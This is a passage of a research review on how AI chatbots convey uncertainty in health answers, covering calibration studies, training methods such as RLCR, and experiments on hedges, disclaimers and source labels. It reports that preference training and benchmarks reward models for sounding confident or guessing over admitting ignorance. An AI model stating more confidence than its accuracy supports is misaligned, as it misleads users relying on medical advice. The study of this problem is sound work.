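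GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood and chose the same phrase every time it was given the same numbers. The next best model scored 0.78. For certainty, GPT-5.4 scored only 0.37 and no other model did better, because the models kept choosing moderate phrases such as "somewhat certain". The test's design may partly explain these low scores. Even the least certain forecasts were fairly narrow, with estimates typically within about 7 points of the average, so "highly uncertain" would have been an odd choice. When the researchers scored certainty by how spread out the estimates were, GPT-5.4's result rose to 0.57.

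A model could also use phrases consistently but in its own way. If "fairly sure" always meant 60%, regular users might learn to interpret it. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, looked for such private scales in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each phrase, they averaged the model's internal confidence over all the sentences that contained it, measuring confidence by how much the model's repeated answers agreed.

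GPT-5's average confidence when using a phrase on one set of questions predicted its confidence on similar questions to within about 11 points, but the error grew to 26 points on different sets. In most models, the order of the phrases was more stable than their exact meanings, partly because unhedged sentences formed their own category. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, the correlation between rankings on different sets of questions fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. So someone who has learned what "fairly sure" means in a chatbot's answers about history can't assume it means the same in an answer about chest pain.

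Some models hedge much better when told to. Tao and colleagues found that, on obscure factual questions, telling Claude Sonnet 4 to hedge when uncertain raised its AUROC from 0.62 to 0.82 and cut its ECE from 0.54 to 0.20. The same instruction raised GPT-5's AUROC only from 0.50 to 0.53. Claude evidently had information about its uncertainty that it didn't express by default.

### Why training can remove hedges

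Developers first train a model to predict text, then adjust it to give answers people like. In a common method, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict which ones they prefer. The chatbot then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If people prefer the confident answer when they can't tell which one is right, the chatbot learns to sound confident.

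Ulmer and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which reward models gave plain statements the highest scores and marked down hedged ones. A 2025 study found a similar preference for high certainty, both in a reward model and in a chatbot trained directly on people's preferences. The examples that developers use to teach models to follow instructions may also contribute to this preference. In three of the four public collections that Ulmer and colleagues checked, phrases that strengthen a claim outnumbered those that weaken it. Yona and colleagues cite growing evidence that models' internal confidence is fairly well calibrated before this later training, and that the training then damages the calibration.

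Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that benchmarks also reward guessing over admitting ignorance. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of guessing an answer correctly. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, guessing earns 0.2 points on average and "I don't know" earns zero. If a wrong answer instead lost one point, guessing would lose 0.6 points on average, and the model would score higher by saying "I don't know". *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam among the prominent benchmarks that give no credit for expressing uncertainty.

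Some benchmarks now penalise wrong guesses, including *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which has 6,000 questions. In Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a score of 67 and answers 79% of the questions correctly. A model can raise its score by learning more facts or by recognising what it doesn't know, and Yona and colleagues argue that most progress on factual questions has come from learning more. The penalty also rewards declining to answer more than hedging, unless the benchmark scores "probably roseola" differently from "roseola".

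### Training words to follow confidence

Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, to hedge without being told to:

1. They asked the model each of 200 factual questions ten times and measured how much its answers agreed in meaning.
2. They converted the agreement into one of five levels, from "completely uncertain" to "high".
3. They had stronger models, including GPT-5, write 40 answers to each question at the matching level of confidence.
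4. They trained Qwen3-8B on the resulting 8,000 pairs of questions and answers.

On a different set of questions, the AUROC of its wording rose from 0.50 to 0.73, and its ECE fell from 0.44 to 0.28. On harder questions from the same source as the training examples, the AUROC rose only from 0.48 to 0.58, and the ECE barely fell, from 0.78 to 0.76. The model remained very overconfident about obscure facts, where hedges would have been most useful.

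Fixed training examples also go out of date, because the right hedge depends on what the model knows at the time. Yona and colleagues warn that a model trained to write "I don't know" about a fact it knows learns to express false uncertainty. It may also learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question mentions something rare, instead of using its internal confidence.

Reinforcement learning avoids fixed examples by letting the model try its own answers and rewarding the better ones. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) introduced a version called RLCR, in which the model gives an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. Its reward is:

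reward = correct − (*q* − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the model has a 70% chance of being right. If it states 100% confidence, its reward is 1 when right and −1 when wrong, an average of 0.40. Stating 50% averages 0.45, and stating 70% averages 0.49, the highest possible. The ordinary reward would average 0.70 whatever confidence the model stated, so it would not encourage the model to state its real chance of being right.

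*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the penalty for misplaced confidence can never exceed one point, so a model can't do better by deliberately giving a wrong answer with a confidence of zero. If the penalty were unlimited, that could become the safest choice. *Beyond Binary Rewards* reports that ordinary reinforcement learning damages calibration and that RLCR improves it.

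However, *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that RLCR can reward only the confidence levels a model already tries. If a model nearly always writes 90% or 95%, it has few chances to learn when 40% would be better. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) found that stated confidence still bunched around a few values after RLCR training, and that right and wrong answers shared those values.

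RLCR also expresses confidence as a number, not in words. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) adds a separate step that selects hedges to match a target confidence, treating each hedge as a range of confidence instead of a single percentage, and has a model rewrite the answer to fit them.

Some medical results are encouraging. *From Answers to Arguments* (2026) trained a model in stages to make diagnoses and label each one as low, medium or high confidence. Wrong diagnoses with a high-confidence label made up 3.1% of all its answers, compared with 17.4% for a model trained in a single stage. But the test had only 50 cases, each run five times.

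*Just how sure are you?* (2026) trained two small models on questions about medical images. Even after training, their stated confidence didn't usefully separate right answers from wrong ones on questions that needed several steps of clinical reasoning. Each question had a single right answer, unlike many questions in real conversations. A reply to the parent might name the right virus, give the wrong time for the fever to pass, and correctly advise a visit to the doctor, and no single confidence percentage would describe all three parts.

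## Experiments on hedged chatbot answers

Even perfectly calibrated hedges don't help if readers ignore them, or if one "I'm not sure" makes readers distrust everything else the chatbot wrote. To study how people react, researchers prepare chatbot answers, add signs of uncertainty to some, and count how often people accept the answers.

### "I'm not sure, but"

In the most informative experiment on health questions, *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 Americans eight yes-or-no medical questions that most people couldn't answer from memory. The AI's answers were lightly edited replies from Microsoft's Copilot, collected in July 2023. The researchers chose the questions so that four answers were right and four wrong. Participants could also follow the AI's links or search the web.

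The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. One group got no AI answers and one got answers without hedges. In the other two groups, half of the answers opened with a hedge in place of "Yes" or "No". The hedge was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems").

| | No AI | AI without hedges | AI with first-person hedges | AI with impersonal hedges |
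| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Answered correctly | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
| Confidence in the AI's answer (1 to 5) | – | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 |
| Reported searching the web | 92.9% | 19.1% | 27.0% | 23.2% |
| Minutes per question | 1.57 | 2.13 | 2.10 | 2.03 |

First-person hedges lowered agreement by 6 percentage points and raised accuracy by 9, and both changes were statistically significant. Impersonal hedges also lowered agreement and raised accuracy, but those changes were not statistically significant.

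The researchers also chose at random which answers to hedge, so the AI was as likely to hedge a right answer as a wrong one. A hedge therefore gave readers no information about whether an answer was right, and the experiment tests hedging words rather than calibrated language. Hedges could still raise accuracy because this AI was no better than a coin toss, so almost anything that made people rely on it less was likely to help.

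The gain also only raised scores to about what people would have achieved without the AI. The group with no AI scored 74.2%, slightly above the group with first-person hedges, and took less time. Nearly everyone in the no-AI group searched the web, while most people who had an AI answer didn't. Part of the harm from the unhedged AI probably came from people searching less.

### Right answers and wrong ones

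Kim and colleagues also analysed the questions the AI answered correctly separately from those it answered incorrectly. They hadn't planned this analysis, and it includes only four questions of each kind, so the exact figures are less reliable than those above.

| Group and type of answer | People's accuracy when the AI was right | People's accuracy when the AI was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
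| AI without hedges | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person group, unhedged answers | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person group, hedged answers | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group, unhedged answers | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 83.1% | 48.0% |

A wrong answer from the AI lowered people's accuracy from 64.7% to 33.0%. Hedging the wrong answer made the drop smaller, but about half of the responses were still wrong.

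Hedging a right answer led some people to reject it. First-person hedges lowered people's accuracy by 3 points when the AI was right and raised it by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong. If those figures held for other chatbots, hedges placed at random would raise accuracy only when the chatbot was right less than about 74% of the time. For impersonal hedges, the limit would be about 57%. GPT-5 got 91% of the medical exam questions in the previous section right, and at that level random hedging would make people slightly less accurate. A good chatbot therefore can't get the benefit that Kim and colleagues found just by hedging more often.

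The hedges may also have worked partly by making people warier in general. Across all eight questions, the first-person group was right 75.7% of the time on hedged answers and 73.6% on unhedged ones, which isn't a significant difference. People who never saw a hedge were right only 63.9% of the time. Most of the improvement therefore appeared even on answers without a hedge, which would be unexpected if people treated each hedge as a warning about that particular answer. The pattern was weaker in the impersonal group, and some of it may be due to chance differences between the groups.

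### "I'm not sure" against "It's not clear"

Kim and colleagues conclude that first-person hedges have stronger effects, but their evidence for this is mixed. Only the first-person group differed significantly from the group without hedges, but the two hedged groups didn't differ significantly from each other in agreement or accuracy. Within the hedged groups, agreement was lower for hedged answers than for unhedged ones, and the gap was larger with impersonal hedges (70.9% versus 84.7%, a significant difference) than with first-person hedges (73.4% versus 79.5%, which could be chance).

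The clearest difference was in people's willingness to use the system again, which was 2.91 on a five-point scale with first-person hedges, 3.36 with impersonal ones and 3.25 with none. Some patients have reacted similarly to doctors, giving lower ratings to those who were openly unsure. A company that wants people to keep using its chatbot therefore has a commercial reason to prefer impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear", regardless of which wording is better for users.

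People also interpreted the two wordings somewhat differently. When asked why the AI expressed uncertainty, 20.7% of the first-person group blamed the AI's limitations, compared with 7.4% of the impersonal group. The impersonal group more often thought that the question was hard or that the AI had found conflicting information (51.5% against 41.3%). Each interpretation is sometimes correct. If doctors know whether a drug raises potassium but the chatbot doesn't, "It's not clear" wrongly suggests that nobody knows. "I'm not sure" is misleading when the research conflicts, because it suggests that a better source would settle the matter.

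A few participants thought the hedges were meant to protect the company from liability or to make the AI seem more human, a belief that would give them little reason to check the answer.

### Scores and highlighting in place of words

Companies could also display uncertainty as a number or a colour, in more or less detail. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which percentages helped people decide when to trust an AI system, and others in which people found percentages hard to interpret and act on.

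Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested three levels of detail with 192 Americans, nearly all of them graduates. They borrowed much of their design from Kim and colleagues, including eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether deep vein thrombosis is a common side effect of the contraceptive Ocella. The AI was again right on four. One group saw plain answers, and each of the others saw the same answers with one of these additions:

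- a single score for the whole answer, such as "Uncertainty: 87.0%"
- a diagram of the reasoning, with a score for each step
- red highlighting on individual words, darker where the model had given the word a lower probability

| Display | Agreed with the AI | Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | Answered correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 67.4% | 4.25 | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 65.7% | 4.09 | 61.7% |
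| Each step | 66.9% | 3.96 | 64.6% |
| Each word | 73.0% | 4.16 | 64.8% |

None of the displays improved accuracy, and two had effects a designer would probably not want. Highlighting words made people agree with the AI more, by nearly the same amount whether it was right or wrong. Because a word's probability depends partly on phrasing, a false statement made of predictable words would have little red highlighting, and readers could take that as a sign it was true.

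The diagram of reasoning steps led people to check less. They clicked a source link on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% for people who were shown no uncertainty, and searched the web on 24.7% instead of 34.2%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people treated the diagram as a form of checking. That would be reasonable if the scores were reliable, but both the answers and the scores came from GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, and the researchers deliberately left the scores uncorrected. They suggest that overconfident scores are one reason the displays didn't help.

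People who saw the whole-answer uncertainty scores agreed with wrong answers about as often as people who didn't (55.1% against 51.7%), and overconfidence doesn't fully explain this. The four wrong answers had uncertainty scores of 87%, 75%, 55% and 42%, while three of the right ones had 52%, 21% and 7%. The wrong answers with scores of 55% and 42% look overconfident, but the scores still separated right from wrong fairly well. A reader who reversed every answer with a score above 50% would have got five of these seven questions right, compared with three by always following the AI.

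One possible reason is that the text above the score didn't change. An answer could falsely state that spironolactone "is an FDA-approved drug for treating acne", give two paragraphs of plausible reasons, and then show a score of 55% underneath. Some participants also wrote that they couldn't tell where the scores came from. And people may not naturally read "87% uncertain" as "the opposite is probably true", though it should mean that for a yes-or-no question.

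### What the model knows and what readers think it knows

Most chatbots don't show a confidence score, so readers have to judge an answer from its text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well people do this. They showed 301 Americans answers from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o to general-knowledge and exam questions, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. They compared these estimates with the models' internal probabilities, which the participants never saw.

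The models could separate their own right and wrong answers moderately well, with an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.78, where 0.5 is chance. People who read the models' normal explanations reached only 0.59 or 0.60. They also overestimated the models' accuracy, particularly on multiple-choice questions. The researchers had chosen unusually hard multiple-choice questions, of which GPT-3.5 answered only 55% correctly, so participants who relied on their everyday experience of chatbots would have guessed too high. But the choice of questions can't explain why participants were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

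In a second experiment, the researchers had the models write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and varied the length of the explanations. For GPT-3.5, a typical long explanation had 115 words and a short one 34, while the shortest version only stated the answer and the level of confidence. People's estimates rose with each step up in stated confidence. People also trusted the long explanations most and the shortest version least, although the long ones didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones (an AUROC of 0.54, against 0.57 for the shortest version).

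Chatbots tend to give long explanations. If the parent in the earlier example gets three paragraphs about roseola, the extra detail may restore some of the confidence lost because of the word "probably". If so, a company that tested the hedge without the surrounding paragraphs would overestimate its effect.

### The same phrase in different settings

The effect of a hedge also depends on what other information the reader has. *REL-A.I* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) removed nearly all of it by using a game in which people saw a question and only the opening of the AI's reply, such as "I'm certain it's", with the answer hidden. Relying on the AI won them a point if it was right and lost them one if it was wrong, while saying they would look the answer up scored nothing. Each of the three main experiments had 50 participants.

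In a pilot game that included clinical questions, people relied on the AI 87.5% of the time when it sounded certain, 56.2% when it sounded moderately confident ("I believe it's") and 9.0% when it sounded unsure. That 78.5-point range is much larger than the 6-point drop in agreement that Kim and colleagues found. Their participants could read the whole answer and open its sources, and had to choose yes or no, whereas people in the game saw only the phrase and lost nothing by declining to rely on the AI.

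The effect of a phrase also depended on how the AI usually sounded. People relied on moderately confident phrases about 5 percentage points more often when the AI was otherwise hesitant than when it was otherwise certain. For "I'm pretty sure it's", the gap was 20 points. Readers seem to judge each phrase against the chatbot's usual tone, so a chatbot that normally sounds certain can signal doubt with a mild "I think". Making a chatbot more hesitant overall would therefore also change how readers interpret the phrases that stayed the same.

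People also relied on moderately confident phrases more often for college mathematics (58.5% of the time) than for law (49.6%), perhaps because they expect computers to be good at math. Friendly greetings such as "I'm happy to help!" made the AI seem much warmer but raised reliance by less than 2 points on average. The 30% increase that Zhou and colleagues highlight comes from comparing participants who thought the greeting made the AI seem more competent with those who didn't, so the greeting may not have caused it.

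Readers may hardly notice a mild hedge in a complete medical answer. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 people, mostly in Germany, Britain and Switzerland, 15 short exchanges about problems such as chest pain and a child's fever. Participants rated how confident the chatbot sounded on a scale from 1 to 7. Correct answers averaged 5.4 when the wording was confident and 5.3 when it was tentative. Wrong answers averaged 4.0 with confident wording and 4.1 with tentative wording. The ratings seem to have depended on whether the advice made sense, and hardly at all on its phrasing.

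This is weak evidence that hedges don't work, because an AI wrote the exchanges and nobody checked that the tentative ones sounded tentative. One of them was "It's probably just eye strain or dehydration", in reply to someone with a headache and disturbed vision. "Probably just" contains a hedge but sounds reassuring, and 36% of participants thought this wrong answer was accurate. Only 11% accepted the chatbot's unhedged claim that heartburn is never dangerous. The two answers concern different symptoms, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the wording, but it suggests that a softly worded mistake can be harder to spot than a blunt one.

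### Hedges that follow accuracy

None of these experiments tested a chatbot that worded its answers to health questions more confidently when they were more likely to be right. Steyvers and colleagues came closest with a simulation. Their participants had seen every combination of wording and question, so the researchers kept only the ratings where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, with "not sure" for low confidence and "sure" for high. In this subset, people estimated the model's accuracy more closely and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

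Uncertainty phrasing can help users gauge accuracy, as the researchers' university announced (UC Irvine, 2025), but the participants' own answers didn't improve. Participants could tell that an answer was doubtful but not which answer was right. They followed the AI in 82% of multiple-choice responses. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI would have been right 39% of the time.

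Older experiments with confidence scores had similar results. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) describes one in which people accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones but made no better decisions, because the cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for them. It also cites work by Rechkemmer and Yin, who found that people's acceptance of an AI's answers depended more on the accuracy they had observed than on its stated confidence. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash that clears up by itself may never learn whether the diagnosis was right, and so has little basis for correcting their trust in the chatbot.

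Results from outside medicine are mixed. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment with a music recommendation system, in which accurate signals of confidence raised trust the most and didn't encourage overreliance. Xu, Song and Lee used the word game Codenames and found that a medium level of expressed uncertainty worked better than a high or low one, however accurate the AI was. This finding may not apply to medicine, because a missed blood clot is far more serious than a bad clue in a word game. If it did, it would be a problem for calibrated language, which needs strong hedges on weak answers.

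Readers with medical knowledge are better able to act on doubts about a chatbot's answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6% with the help of a language model. When a physician had been right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 64.6% of the time. The experiment didn't test hedges, but it shows physicians falling back on their own answers, which most patients don't have.

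These experiments mostly scored people on whether they found the correct answer, but the best response to a medical hedge is often to have someone check. The man with a potassium reading of 6.8 doesn't have to work out whether the reading is real, as long as he is worried enough to have the test repeated. The game in which people could decline to rely on the AI is closer to his situation than a yes-or-no quiz is, and the wording made a very large difference in that game. A hedge may therefore be more useful to patients than the accuracy scores suggest, provided that the answer also tells them where to go for a check.

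### Volunteers with nothing at stake

Kim and colleagues assigned the wording at random, which let them show that the hedges themselves changed how often people accepted an answer. It is much less certain that the effect would be the same size in real patients.

Participants in Kim's experiment earned $5 for about 20 minutes' work, and those in Villavicencio's earned $12 an hour. Neither group had symptoms to describe or could ask the AI a follow-up question. In both experiments, the researchers excluded about a third of participants, mainly for failing attention or data-quality checks. This reduces noise in the measurements but leaves out careless readers, who may be the most likely to miss a hedge.

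People who are really ill might check a chatbot's answer more or less often than volunteers in an experiment do. Someone with chest pain has far more reason to check, but may also be frightened, in a hurry, or hoping to hear that it is nothing. Villavicencio's participants had a search box beside the AI's answer, which made checking easier than it would be at home in the middle of the night. Many of them said they already knew that chatbots make mistakes.

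The experiments were also too short to show what happens as people get used to hedges. Over eight questions, participants can notice "I'm not sure, but" but may not learn whether it tracks accuracy. After several months, regular users might learn to rely on hedges that do and ignore those that don't. If so, short experiments would overstate the long-run effect of random hedges and understate that of calibrated ones.

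## Experiments on disclaimers and source labels

No experiment seems to have tested the effect of the sentence "I'm not a doctor" by comparing what people do after reading chatbot answers that are identical except for that sentence. In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues give "Please note, I am not a doctor" as an example of one kind of model answer, but they tested models, not readers. Existing experiments cover related warnings, such as a spoken line about doctors, cards about how chatbots go wrong, reminders to check an answer, and labels showing who wrote it.

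### A spoken line about doctors

The closest test dates from spring 2020, before ChatGPT, and used simulated voice assistants similar to Siri and Alexa. Bickmore, Ólafsson and O'Leary (2021), in *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants*, had 32 adults read out questions about medicines. In one, a person with asthma who takes a blood thinner wants something for a headache. The assistant listed painkillers including Advil and aspirin, which could be dangerous for that person. All the advice in the experiment was potentially harmful to the person asking.

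Each participant used four assistants, two of which ended by saying that their information was "not an alternative to medical advice from a doctor". Participants said they would contact a health professional in 19 of the 64 cases with this disclaimer, compared with 4 of the 64 without it.

That is a large effect for one sentence, but it doesn't show that the disclaimer stopped people from following the harmful advice. Participants said they would follow it in 54 of the 128 cases. Bickmore and colleagues report a significant reduction in those choices only when the assistant garbled the question while repeating it back. Two of the four assistants did this, and participants chose the harmful advice 21 times with them, compared with 33 times with the two that repeated the question correctly. The garbled question showed people that something had gone wrong with that particular answer, whereas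 the disclaimer was the same for every question.

The disclaimer's wording also makes the result hard to apply to "I'm not a doctor". It mentioned a doctor without telling anyone to see one, but a participant later remembered it as "consult your doctor". Some of the effect may therefore have come from people treating the disclaimer as a referral. And because every answer was bad, the experiment couldn't measure underreliance, such as whether the disclaimer would also make people call a doctor about good advice.

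Denecke and Gabarron varied the tone of medical chats and added disclaimers to some of them. The disclaimers had mixed effects on people's willingness to seek a second opinion, depending on the symptoms in the chat. Denecke and Gabarron conclude that disclaimers are not a reliable safeguard against overreliance. The accuracy of the advice affected trust much more than the disclaimers did.

### Cards that explain the risks

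A company could also explain in detail how chatbots go wrong. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou and colleagues randomly assigned 500 American adults to five groups. One group saw only the generic notice "AI can make mistakes" at the bottom of sample conversations. The other four groups first read a series of cards, each of which named a risk, showed a health conversation in which it occurred, and explained what was wrong with the chatbot's reply.

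The cards came in four versions. Two covered the risks of chatbots in general, and two covered the risks of using them for health. One version in each pair also explained the features of language models that cause those risks, such as the difficulty of tracing where a claim came from. All 500 people then read the same five conversations, with replies from GPT-5.2, and rated their trust in AI for health information.

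Average trust was 3.13 out of 5 in the group with only the generic notice and 2.73 in the groups with cards, a difference of just under half a standard deviation. The health-specific cards lowered trust more than the general ones, even though the general cards also used health examples. Explaining how language models work had no clear effect.

The cards didn't make people more confident about when to rely on a chatbot. Their confidence averaged 3.97 with the notice and 3.85 with the cards, a difference that could be due to chance. In written comments, many people concluded that they should verify important information, but few said what they would verify or how. One participant thought each bad reply on the cards should have been just a warning to "CONSULT A REAL DOCTOR".

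Zhou and colleagues also tested how much people knew about AI, using two quiz questions. Among people who saw only the generic notice, those who knew least trusted chatbots most and were surest about when to use them. The cards lowered trust more among people who knew less, which narrowed the gap in trust. With the cards, only people who knew more became surer about when to rely on a chatbot, while people who don't enjoy analytical thinking became less sure of this. These results are exploratory and come from at least ten comparisons, so some may be due to chance.

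The effect also seemed to depend on the task. People rated how comfortable they would be using a chatbot and an ordinary web search for each of five purposes. The table shows how far the cards shifted their preference away from the chatbot.

| Purpose | Shift, in standard deviations | Statistically significant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Managing a condition or impairment | 0.30 | Yes |
| Medical questions | 0.29 | Yes |
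| Therapeutic support for mental health | 0.25 | No |
| Healthy living | 0.11 | No |
| Emotional companionship | 0.07 | No |

The figure for mental health support is close to the two significant ones, so the cards may well have an effect there too. People preferred a chatbot to a search engine only for companionship, whether or not they saw the cards. For medical questions, people shifted toward web search, which Zhou and colleagues had told participants can lead to anything from a government agency's website to Reddit. Someone who reads a forum about a rash instead of asking a chatbot isn't necessarily safer.

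### What a fall in trust can and can't show

Every group in this experiment saw at least the generic notice, so the results show that a long, specific warning lowers trust more than a short, vague one, but not whether the short one has any effect.

Zhou and colleagues also measured attitudes rather than behavior. People filled in the questionnaire soon after reading about a series of chatbot failures, and nobody had to decide whether to take a medicine or go to hospital. Trust and reliance can differ. A person who rates chatbots 2 out of 5 may still follow a chatbot's advice when the clinic is closed. An experiment in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* therefore measures trust and reliance separately.

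The more basic problem is that the experiment didn't test whether trust became better calibrated. Participants never had to say which of the five replies were right, so the results can't show whether the cards would help them reject wrong answers or only make them reject more answers of every kind. Zhou and colleagues regard the general fall in trust as a correction, partly because it brought people who knew little about AI closer to those who knew more. This is reasonable, since better-informed people probably have a more realistic view, but their trust doesn't measure the chatbot's accuracy, and they could be too wary. One participant objected that the chatbot on the cards was much worse than any they had used.

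### A reminder to check the answer

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, asked 400 Americans to answer two logic questions from the law school admission test and to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographs of jars. People first answered on their own, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers chose the advice at random, so half of the advice on the logic questions was wrong.

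One group saw the advice with a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information" and said the chatbot might not know the full context. The table compares this group with the one that saw the advice alone, and includes only cases where the advice differed from a person's first answer. For the jars, people counted as following the advice if they moved their answer more than halfway toward it.

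| | No disclaimer | Disclaimer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logic: followed right advice | 66% | 71% |
| Logic: followed wrong advice | 56% | 44% |
| Jars: followed helpful advice | 80% | 74% |
| Jars: followed unhelpful advice | 61% | 53% |

On the logic questions, overreliance fell by 12 points and underreliance by 5. Neither change was clearly significant by itself, but the ratio between how often people followed helpful advice and how often they followed unhelpful advice improved significantly (p = 0.04). Bo and colleagues tested three kinds of intervention on several measures, so this one result could be due to chance. With the jars, people followed both kinds of advice slightly less often, and the ratio barely changed.

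The fixed sentence probably helped people tell right advice from wrong by prompting some of them to check, since it contains no information about which advice is right. Someone who has just worked through a logic question can reread the chatbot's argument and may spot the flaw, but nobody can count the beans hidden in the middle of a jar. If this is right, "verify this information" helps only people who can verify it.

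A medical question can resemble either task. A user who asks whether two medicines are safe together can read the leaflet in the packet or ask a pharmacist. The parent of the child with the rash can't check a diagnosis that way at home, and may become more doubtful about everything the chatbot wrote. The experiment had no medical questions, so this is a guess about how its results would apply to them.

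On the logic questions, people who saw the disclaimer also gained less confidence from following wrong advice than from following right advice, which wasn't true of the group without it. But their final answers weren't significantly more accurate, and they found the advice less helpful.

*The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust* (Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem, 2026) describes a 2024 study of chatbots in general by Metzger and colleagues. Disclaimers about the chatbot's limitations didn't change how much people trusted it, but an assertive writing style did. If the same holds for medical answers, a company might achieve more by making its chatbot sound less authoritative than by adding a disclaimer. That is uncertain, because tone hardly affected how confident the chatbot seemed in Denecke and Gabarron's experiment with medical chats.

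### The same advice from a nurse, an AI nurse or ChatGPT

Researchers can keep medical advice the same and change only its stated source to test how people react to learning that no medical professional wrote it. In July 2025, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg showed 1,502 American adults advice on eating eggs when you have high cholesterol, going to the emergency room for chest discomfort, and freezing eggs to preserve fertility (*Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, 2026). They told each person that the advice came from a licensed human nurse, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT. The table gives the average ratings for the first two topics.

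| Stated source | Credibility of the advice (1 to 5) | Should the patient follow it? (1 to 4) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human nurse | 3.53 | 3.36 |
| AI nurse | 3.13 | 3.20 |
| ChatGPT | 3.21 | 3.22 |

People found the human nurse's advice more credible, but the label had only a small effect on whether they thought the patient should follow it. The two AI sources didn't differ significantly on either question, so a medical title didn't measurably increase credibility when people knew the source was an AI. The results might be worse if people mistook a chatbot for a human nurse, since it could gain the nurse's extra credibility.

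Sounding like common sense affected people's willingness to say the patient should follow the advice more than the label did. Half of the participants read advice they would expect, such as going to the emergency room with chest discomfort. The rest read surprising but accurate advice, such as treating the discomfort as acid reflux because the patient's circumstances made a heart attack unlikely. Participants rated the surprising advice 0.28 points lower on whether the patient should follow it, about twice the effect of the AI labels. They were especially reluctant to accept surprising advice about chest discomfort.

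The AI labels lowered the ratings by about the same amount for expected and surprising advice. Even the surprising advice was accurate, so wariness of AI in this experiment could only have led people away from good advice. The researchers removed anyone who couldn't correctly name the source, so the effect might be smaller in real life, where users can overlook or forget a label.

Distrust of AI seems to extend to doctors who use it. Medical Xpress' *Study shows people place little trust in Dr. ChatGPT* (2024) describes an experiment by psychologists at the University of Würzburg in which people rated advice as less reliable and less empathetic if they believed an AI was involved, even when they thought a doctor had written it with an AI's help. They were also less willing to follow such advice.

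However, an AI label doesn't lower everyone's trust. In Landrum's experiment, people who were sceptical of medicine, for example because they thought they understood their health better than most doctors, tended to rate the AI nurse as more competent. Such people might trust a chatbot more if it says "I'm not a doctor", although nobody has tested this.

How a chatbot presents itself can also affect how capable it seems. Degachi and colleagues cite one study in which users found a chatbot harder to use when it posed as a nursing student than when it posed as a nurse or doctor. In another, people were less likely to describe chatbots as competent if the chatbots referred them to health professionals at a local hospital. A company that wants its chatbot to seem capable therefore has a reason to avoid modest titles and referrals, even when they would be useful.

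### When a label works as a warning

A useful warning widens the gap between how often people follow correct advice and how often they follow wrong advice. On the logic questions, the disclaimer widened this gap from 10 to 27 percentage points. A label that lowered both rates equally would be worthwhile only if the mistakes it prevented mattered more than the good advice it led people to reject.

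A label could even narrow the gap in trust between more and less accurate answers. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, randomly told 100 people that the medical answers they were reading came from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor assisted by AI. The labels mostly made little difference, but people trusted the more accurate AI answers significantly less when they were labeled "AI" than when they were labeled "Doctor". The same change of label had no significant effect on trust in the less accurate AI answers, which are the ones a warning should make people trust less. With only about 33 people per label, though, the experiment is too small to establish that the two effects differ.

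### Trust in inaccurate answers

The same researchers, led by a team at MIT, are better known for finding that people trust inaccurate AI answers about as much as answers from doctors. They took 150 patient questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors reply to the public, and had GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians rated 56% of GPT-3's answers as high in accuracy and 44% as low. In one experiment, 96 people each rated ten answers without knowing who had written them.

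| Answer written by | Called valid | Trust (1 to 5) | Would follow the advice (1 to 5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| GPT-3, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| GPT-3, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |

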